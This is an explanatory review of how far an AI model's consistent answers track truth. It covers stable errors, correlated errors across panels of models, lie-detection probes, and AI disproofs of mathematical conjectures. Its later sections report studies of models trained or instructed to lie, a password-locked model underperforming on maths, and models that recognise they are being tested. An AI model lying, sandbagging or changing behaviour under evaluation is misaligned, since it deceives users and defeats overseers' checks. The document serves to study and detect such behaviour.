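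In Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-training again made this problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and after post-training, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

The same questions tended to produce confident errors in both settings. For Llama on trivia, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error in either setting did so in both, compared with 4% for random selections of errors, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation. The Alice and Bob setting has another weakness, which the child's message doesn't share. In it, most students get at most three of four questions right and Bob only needs to pass, so a model that gives a wrong answer may be playing Bob accurately.

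Resampling within one setting would miss these errors, but asking the question plainly would reveal them, because the model knows the answer. A request to list the mistakes in a paper is also a setting, so if Claude raised the objection in response to one, the tester should also ask in a new conversation, without mentioning mistakes, whether the paper's comparison is sound.

### How many errors are stable

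Li and colleagues found that about 12% of LLaMA 3 8B's wrong answers to questions about Wikipedia passages were the same in all ten samples. For example, their untuned model answered every time that the Denver Broncos wore orange in Super Bowl 50, although they wore white.

This 12% is a share of all wrong answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' 68.4% concerns errors selected for high confidence, so the two figures do not conflict. Those confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' mistakes. Most errors by small models on short factual questions therefore seem to be unstable, which is why semantic entropy works fairly well there.

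A share that low would make a large difference to the astrophysicist. Suppose the objection again has a 10% chance of being an insight, but only 12% of the possible errors are systematic and the rest are confabulations. One pass then raises the chance of an insight to 34% instead of 18%. However, she has no reason to expect the same mix in her field. Trivia questions often concern facts that the model has barely learned and has to guess, whereas a criticism of a paper may come from a habit of reasoning that the model applies everywhere.

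### Training models to vary when they are unsure

Li and colleagues tried to make stable errors unstable. They trained models on several wordings of the same correct answer, then trained them to prefer varied sets of wordings to repetitive ones. They hoped that a model would then vary only its wording when it had learned the answer, but would also vary its meaning when it was guessing. After this training, the answers about the Broncos included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. Most were still wrong, but semantic entropy could now flag them.

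The average AUROC across three models and three sets of questions rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of task, without the varied wordings, reached 0.74, so it accounts for about half of the gain. The combined training also lowered accuracy on trivia by 5 to 8 percentage points, although the preference stage alone left accuracy almost unchanged.

The researchers also used the retrained models to test answers from the original ones. This would suit a tester who wants to examine a model without altering it, but the average AUROC was only 0.69, slightly lower than for resampling the original model. The benefit of retraining seems to apply mainly to the retrained model's own answers.

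The method can only expose errors that the model is in some sense unsure about. If the model has learned a misconception as firmly as a fact, it should learn to express it in many different ways. Li and colleagues did not test correct answers that the model reaches only by difficult reasoning, and training might make those answers less stable along with the errors.

### Limiting the growth of confidence

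Huang and colleagues propose changing post-training. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The loss for a pair with margin m is −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, which truth probes also use to produce a score. This loss keeps falling as m grows, so training keeps pushing the model to widen the margin, even when the model has no knowledge of the subject.

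Their version replaces m with the smaller of m and a ceiling:

ceiling = M₀ exp(−γH / ln V)

H is the original model's uncertainty about the first token, measured as entropy, V is its vocabulary size, and M₀ and γ are constants. With M₀ = 3.8, γ = 1 and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 3.8 if the model was certain and about 2.85 if H was 3 nats. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, it no longer changes the model.

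After one pass through the training data, the ceiling reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 without it to 1,591 with it. After eight passes, the reduction was 35.3%, from 2,409 to 1,559. The model already made 1,615 such errors before this extra training, so the ceiling mainly prevented prolonged training from adding more and left most of the existing ones in place. It would also do little to correct a misconception from the first stage of training, because the original model's entropy would be low and the ceiling correspondingly high.

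### Uncertainty left in the last layer

The next proposal, final-layer entropy, needs no retraining. It measures how widely a model spreads probability across tokens. Even when the first choice has a probability of 0.95, the remaining 0.05 can be concentrated on one alternative or spread over thousands. Among confident answers, final-layer entropy separated wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen3-8B, better than agreement between samples did in the same experiment.

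Most of that information is already in the answer's probability, which scored 0.661 and 0.723. When the researchers kept only the 80% of confident answers with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. Keeping the 80% with the highest probability gave the same results. Final-layer entropy therefore measures the model's confidence slightly better, but more than a fifth of the answers kept are still wrong. A tester also needs the full list of token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their best models.

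### Larger and newer models

These measurements of stable errors come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models did no better. Qwen3-14B made confident errors on 9.3% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 7.9%, and Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain. Comparisons across a twofold or threefold difference in size are weak evidence about frontier models, which have much more knowledge, reason at length before answering and can often run code or search the web. Farquhar and colleagues did test GPT-4 on biographies, but their AUROC does not separate its stable errors from its confabulations.

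Frontier models probably make fewer mistakes on this kind of trivia, but their stable answers are not necessarily more trustworthy, because the ratio of insights to systematic errors could stay the same. If better training removed every confabulation from the opening example but left that ratio at 1 to 4, nearly all the contrarian answers would be stable, and four in five would be wrong.

Researchers could measure this share without seeing a model's token probabilities. They would need a set of disputed claims that evidence has since settled, and a model whose training data did not include the outcomes. They could ask the model about each claim twenty times and count how many of the unanimous contrarian answers were false. None of these studies reports such a count for Claude Opus 5.5 or any other leading model of 2026.

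## Agreement between different models and their shared errors

A model's agreement with itself reveals little about its systematic errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. The most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, and only 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed on it. An obvious remedy is to ask models from other companies. If Claude's objection to the galaxy paper comes from a quirk of Anthropic's training, GPT and Gemini should not share it.

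### How many votes a panel is worth

This remedy works fully only if the models' errors are independent. Give each model a score of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If every model's score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the average over n models has variance:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent models would give σ²/n, so the panel is worth this many independent votes:

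effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n models have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 15 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 15/8, or about 1.9. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Models asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
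| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) use this formula in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* but warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. One reason is that models can fail on the same question and still give different wrong answers. Their disagreement then at least alerts the tester to a possible error. A unanimous error occurs only when all the models give the same wrong answer.

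### Measurements of shared error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

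Accurate models also agree often because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, similarity rose with accuracy. The rise was steeper among post-trained models, and harder questions explained little of it.

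In a separate test, Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even when the analysis controlled for accuracy. Asking GPT whether Claude's objection is sound is therefore a weaker check than asking GPT the underlying question without showing it Claude's answer.

Hossain and colleagues used the most recent models of any of these studies. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and the table covers the same 400 pairs for every panel.

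| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six frontier models and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

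The three leading models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing in weaker models raised the number of effective votes, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the high correlation. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small models, did not change the correlation on these pairs, and training small models on preferences slightly reduced the correlation among them.

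Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the pairs. Each judge would then appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, as these three did, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. The researchers added random label errors for the ten small-model judges and found little effect, but those judges were wrong over a third of the time, so a few bad labels would matter much less for them.

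For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this figure is the share choosing the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, which would raise the average even without shared misconceptions.

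The vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If the models had made independent errors with the same average accuracy of about 75%, a majority of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions, so shared errors made the vote much less accurate. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it can help when no ranking of the models exists, as is the case for contrarian claims about galaxies.

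### The case for a jury of models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for asking several models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem once each, without seeing the 12 solutions or each other's work. Their most common answer determined which solution to select. Liu compared this jury with four reward models, which are trained to score solutions and could read the full reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method selected a correct answer.

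| How the solution was chosen | MATH-500, competition maths | AIME 2024, 30 problems | GPQA Diamond, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over Qwen's 12 solutions | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Best of the four reward models | 95.6 | 56.7 | 32.3 |
| Jury of four models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Right answer present among the 12 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

The jury's lead over the best reward model on MATH-500 and GPQA is small enough to be due to chance, but the jury matched the trained models without any training of its own.

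Liu attributes the result to differences in the models' errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between families. The formula for effective votes gives about 1.7 votes for four models from different families and less than 1.5 for even unlimited samples from one model. When Liu used votes to answer the AIME 2024 problems directly, the four models scored 70.0% and 32 samples from Qwen scored 43.3%. Panels of distinct models still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points when Liu matched them for size and accuracy.

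Liu also calculates the "shared-error floor", the chance that all M models agree on the same wrong answer:

floor = s^M × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

Here a is the models' average accuracy, and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. For three models that are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the chance that all three are wrong from 0.8% to 8.8%. If s is 0.8, all three give the same wrong answer 4.5% of the time, and no measure of agreement can detect those cases.

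The measured floor, the share of questions on which all the models agreed on a wrong answer, was zero on AIME, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figures imply that the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of 198 questions and wrong on six of those. Liu found shared habits behind such errors, such as linking an absorption line to the substance it most commonly traces in astronomy.

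The science results need to be replicated, because the jury's vote was right on only 36.9% of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, scored between 51% and 58% in Ding's study, so the set-up may have lowered the jury's score. Liu also concedes that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in strength, as they did on Colombian law.

### When one model disagrees with the others

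A panel of models can also outvote the one that is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions separately, then debate them for two rounds. The final votes split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5%). That share ranged from 14% on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, to 47% on commonsense questions. The researchers calculated that always siding with the dissenter would have cut accuracy by 19 percentage points.

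GPT-4o read the debates and did worse than the majority vote, correcting 70 wrong majorities but overturning 94 right ones. A small classifier did better, correcting 39 and overturning 9. It used features of the debate such as how often the other models endorsed each side's reasoning. Its performance on new questions would probably be lower, because He and colleagues chose its cut-off for each question set using results on the same questions.

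Their results also cast doubt on unanimous answers reached after a debate. WinoGrande questions have only two options, so the reported totals show how often each kind of vote was right. Two-to-one majorities were right on 129 of 150 questions (86%), while unanimous answers were right on about 152 of 182 (84%). The models may have persuaded each other to agree, which Liu's jury could not do. The astrophysicist should therefore record each model's answer before any model sees another's.

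When the models' answers differ, she can compare their arguments at the first step where they diverge. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this for panels of small Llama and Qwen models. On problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time in school maths and 82% in contest maths. If Claude and GPT disagree about which calibration the galaxy paper used, she can check the paper.

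### When several models contradict the experts

Now suppose Claude, GPT and Gemini all produce the objection. They were trained on much the same astronomy literature, so if they only repeated it, all three would agree with the paper's result. Their shared objection therefore looks more informative than shared agreement with the textbooks would.

The studies of shared error don't show how often models are right when they disagree with the answer key, because they count every such disagreement as a mistake. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) lists 172 "unanimous errors" among 3,000 items about writing systems, in which four models agreed with each other but not with the reference database. Under that definition, a unanimous error could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the database. In the Colombian study, all 15 models missed five questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute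 one to ambiguity, one to a missing document and one to contested doctrine about when criminal law begins to protect life.

Joint dissent is also weak evidence if something other than the truth could lead all the models to it. In this invented example with three models, the objection has a 10% chance of being right before anyone asks a model. If it is right, each model independently raises it 40% of the time. If it is wrong, a common cause sometimes makes all three raise it, and otherwise each raises it independently 5% of the time.

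| Chance of a common cause if the objection is wrong | Chance it is right after Claude raises it | Chance it is right after all three raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 98% |
| 2% | 39% | 26% |
| 10% | 23% | 7% |

If the three models' agreement has no common cause, the objection is almost certainly true. With even a 2% chance of a common cause, the objection is less credible when all three models raise it than when Claude alone does. True objections are hard to find in this example, so all three models find one only 6.4% of the time, and unanimity is evidence of a common cause. If true objections were easier to find, agreement would be stronger evidence that the objection is true.

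The astrophysicist can look for several common causes:

| Possible common cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| All the models read the same criticism, perhaps the X post that listed Claude's objection. | Turn off web search and ask models whose training data predate the criticism. |
| One model learned from another's answers. | Look for shared incidental mistakes, such as the same invented reference. |
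| Training rewarded all of them for finding faults. | Ask for a verdict on similar papers that specialists have checked and found sound. |
| The question hinted at the objection. | Ask neutrally, in new conversations. |

A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying if other models don't make it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a baseline based on how often the remaining models' wrong answers to the same question match.

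The objection would be better supported if the models reached it by different arguments. For example, Claude might find that the paper mixed calibrations, while GPT, given only the galaxy data, calculates that the match disappears under a single calibration. A tendency to criticise calibrations could explain Claude's finding, but not GPT's calculation if it is correct.

The test with sound papers directly estimates the chance of a common cause, but it needs many papers. If the three models jointly raise a false calibration objection against none of 60 sound papers, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 sound papers, again with no joint false objection, and in the invented example a 2% rate still leaves the objection more likely wrong than right.

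## Deliberate falsehoods that stay consistent

If training rewarded Claude for finding faults, Claude might object to the galaxy paper even though its internal states represent the comparison as sound. The reward would then determine the answer, not the random seed, so the answer may stay the same when the seed or wording changes. Farquhar and colleagues don't count such falsehoods as confabulations.

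### Lying and being wrong

A deliberate falsehood differs from a systematic error only in the model's internal representation, so a tester needs evidence of what the model believes. Most researchers in this field use "lie" for any statement that a model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

The usual method compares a model's answers in two settings. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) records what a model says about a fact without pressure to lie, then asks again under pressure and checks whether the answers conflict. This measures honesty separately from accuracy. The comparison doesn't require knowing the truth, so it suits contrarian claims.

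But answers can conflict by chance. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with or without pressure, the neutral answer will be right and the pressured answer wrong in 16% of comparisons, even if the model never lies.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes other innocent explanations for false answers. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex. A model may also treat the situation as fiction. When a MASK prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret-service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it added stage directions about its posture and facial expression. The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen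 did not have the same effect.

Smith and colleagues accept that asking a model the same question in several wordings often shows what it believes in a given setting. But the method fails if the model is keeping up a lie in that setting. The tester then has to infer the belief from other settings, where the model may believe something different.

### Unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tried to detect lies by asking follow-up questions unrelated to the subject of the lie. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie in reply to questions it normally answered correctly. After each reply, they asked the same 48 yes-or-no questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. Some were about lying or plain facts, and others had no right answer, such as a request to pick yes or no at random. They then trained a classifier to tell from the answers whether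 the model had just lied.

The AUROC was above 0.99 on new topics. It was 0.76 when the model lied without being told to, in order to reach a goal such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When the model wrongly agreed with a user's suggestion, the AUROC was only 0.42. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the model's chosen word raised that to 0.74.

The classifier seems to measure whether the model is inclined to lie next. Its scores correlated strongly with how often the model lied later, and they stayed low when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones. It can therefore miss a lie if the model is about to become truthful again. It still reached 0.98 when GPT-3.5 lied about only one topic.

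### Probes for deception

A deception probe works like a truth probe but usually learns from honest and dishonest replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one in 2025 on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the alarm threshold from single tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test, down from 96%.

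Another problem with instructed lies is that the model is also obeying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes confuse obedience with truth. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant.

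At first, every false reply followed a role prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of reply after the role prompt. In a separate test, they asked for sums such as 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B.

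| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the role prompt | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
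| Facts, plus true answers that disobey instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the last row. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.98 on roles that were not in its training data is better evidence. Even so, they expect that other misleading features remain.

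Another such feature is the probability the model assigns to a reply. The probe in the top row scored only 0.40 when earlier examples in the prompt had made false answers more likely than true ones. A probe that treats improbable text as dishonest would be biased against contrarian conclusions, since a model trained on the astronomy literature will often assign a higher probability to the accepted view.

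*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recounts that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions also often flag fiction and role-play, which deceive nobody. Many test sets still rely on instructed lies. In the data that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses for its main probes, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right.

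### Lies that training produced

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to hide something without any instruction in the prompt. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. One assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. It wrote both the belief and the plan to deny it in its reasoning. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms for the speaker.

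To test whether the belief extended beyond the training examples, the researchers wrote new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly. The models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained belief in 60% of these cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%.

The next table compares three detectors on lies that models were instructed or trained to tell. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognized as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

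| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still ranked many trained lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the researchers had set the alarm threshold using ordinary requests, and it worked poorly for the trained lies. The astrophysicist could not easily correct this, because she has no labelled lies about galaxies to set a better threshold with.

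A "no lie" result would therefore reassure her very little. If the "did you lie?" probe still flagged 1% of honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean it caught 31% of lies. A "no lie" result would then lower her estimate of the chance of a lie from 10% to about 7%, or only to 9.6% with the Goldowsky-Dill probe.

A judge model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of that success comes from the design, because the researchers kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. More generally, Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers must detect what a model believes before they can show that it is lying, so every verified test lie is one that somebody could already detect in some way.

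Across 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. It is unknown whether this also holds for trained lies.

### Asking the model whether it lied

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*) collected about 200,000 replies in 12 settings, many of which gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, a chess program faced shutdown if it played too well. After training on half of the lie types, Gemma 3 models recognised their own lies of those types with an AUROC of 0.95, but only 0.70 to 0.75 for the other types.

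The labels were also uncertain. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about how they arose, roughly a quarter of the labels changed. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may therefore be labeling errors.

Asking a model whether "the assistant" had lied in a transcript worked better than asking "Did you lie?". The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question addresses it directly.

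Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, gave older Claude models the same kind of task in five settings. Three of the settings used models trained to lie or conceal something. Asking a model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method used a version of the model with extra honesty training and reached 0.88.

Some apparent admissions were weak evidence. One model had learned to do badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, it described 77% of the wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones. If half the solutions were wrong, such a message would raise the chance of an error only from 50% to 66%.

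Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied falsehoods that researchers had not created for a test. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly.

An occasional correct answer shows that a model has learned the facts, but not that it represents its usual answer as false. It may have learned two conflicting accounts and represent neither firmly as true. Better evidence comes from a test by Casademunt and colleagues, in which a censored model classified its own replies nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

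### Whether lying costs consistency

An honest model can answer every question from one account of the facts, but a model that lies also needs a false account and must choose between the two whenever a question is relevant to the lie. In a new conversation, it usually can't see its earlier answers, so it has to produce the same false account again. If this is difficult, repeated questions should expose the lie.

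Some lies are harder to detect by resampling than others. A model told only to lie about where the Eiffel Tower stands can name London in one sample and Rome in another, so resampling may flag it even though the decision to lie never changes. A denial such as "I don't know your gender" leaves less room for variation because it is the same lie in every sample.

The censored Qwen3 models support the argument, because resampling sometimes produced true answers. How often this happens in general is unclear, since Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers. The gender model also supports the argument, because its denials were consistent with each other but its French translations showed that they were false.

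Some models keep up a lie under questioning, which is evidence for the opposite view. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 follow-up questions, it reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases without being told to. Cooney and colleagues' models could state the truth in their reasoning and deny it in the same reply, so they handled both accounts at once. Wang and colleagues caution that their models had learned to lie, but not to defend the lies coherently in other contexts. Their results may make lies look easier to expose than they would be if training had rewarded a coherent defence.

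Like coherent errors under cross-examination, lies are harder to keep up when they imply more, so the argument is weakest for narrow claims. Claude could keep up a false objection about one paper's calibrations with only a few false statements and answer everything else honestly. If it contradicted the objection elsewhere, that wouldn't prove it had lied, because a genuine insight can also conflict with Claude's other answers.

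### Models that recognise a test

A model may answer differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and a detector's measured error rates would then be a poor guide to ordinary use. To measure this recognition, Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the system prompts from MASK and asked for the most likely job of someone who would write them. "AI safety researcher" and "AI engineer" were very common answers for the MASK prompts but uncommon for a control set of prompts from real applications.

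This measurement dates from November 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the one tested. Gemini could recognise the tests when a question drew attention to their source, but the measurement does not show whether it recognised them while answering or whether its answers changed. Cooney and colleagues knew of no direct study of whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation of lie detectors.

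The astrophysicist can run a limited check herself. She can present the same evidence in two settings, asking about the calibrations once in an obvious test and once during ordinary work, such as drafting a referee's report. If Claude raises the objection in only one setting, its consistency there is weak evidence of what it believes.

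## Surprising AI results that were later checked

Studying how stability relates to truth in practice requires surprising AI answers whose truth someone later established by other means. Most well-documented cases come from mathematics, where AI systems have disproved conjectures that experts believed, and where people or computers can check the argument line by line.

### A conjecture that most experts believed

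In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 1, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more pairs.

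OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. The model replaced the square grid with grids in many dimensions, built from algebraic number fields, and projected them onto the plane. For infinitely many values of n, these give at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014.

The disproof was a contrarian conclusion. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. The disproof also fits the definition of a genuine insight, because the proof is valid and the model's written reasoning gives a sensible motive for trying number fields, namely that the best arrangements might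 need algebraic numbers of enormous degree.

OpenAI verified the proof before measuring how often its models could repeat the result. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the company's chart shows that the model succeeded in only about half of its runs, even with the largest token budget. If the other runs had all defended the conjecture, the semantic entropy would have been 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers, and the test would have flagged a correct disproof as a likely confabulation. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. A framing test might count such a change against the answer, even though the hint led the model to the correct one.

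OpenAI did not mention any rewording or cross-examination in its announcement. Outside mathematicians settled the matter by reading the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version. A quick numerical check could have misled them. *Understanding AI* shows a similar arrangement of 1,345 points with 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points. The new kind of arrangement has more unit distances than a square grid only when the number of points is very large.

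### Repeated attempts at open problems

OpenAI chose which success to announce. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoided this selection bias by fixing a list of 68 conjectures in advance, all open in August 2026, and reporting every failure. It was written by Tom Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. They gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, the proof-checking program. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

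The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and it resolved three more conjectures.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments, on first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1, on sets of numbers whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| #74, on infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| #126, on the prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
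| #548, on trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| #571, on growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Erdős made the first conjecture in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 4}, in which every subset has a different sum. Continuing to double gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction. For #74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of graph could need infinitely many colours. Astra showed that three colours always suffice under a strict enough condition.

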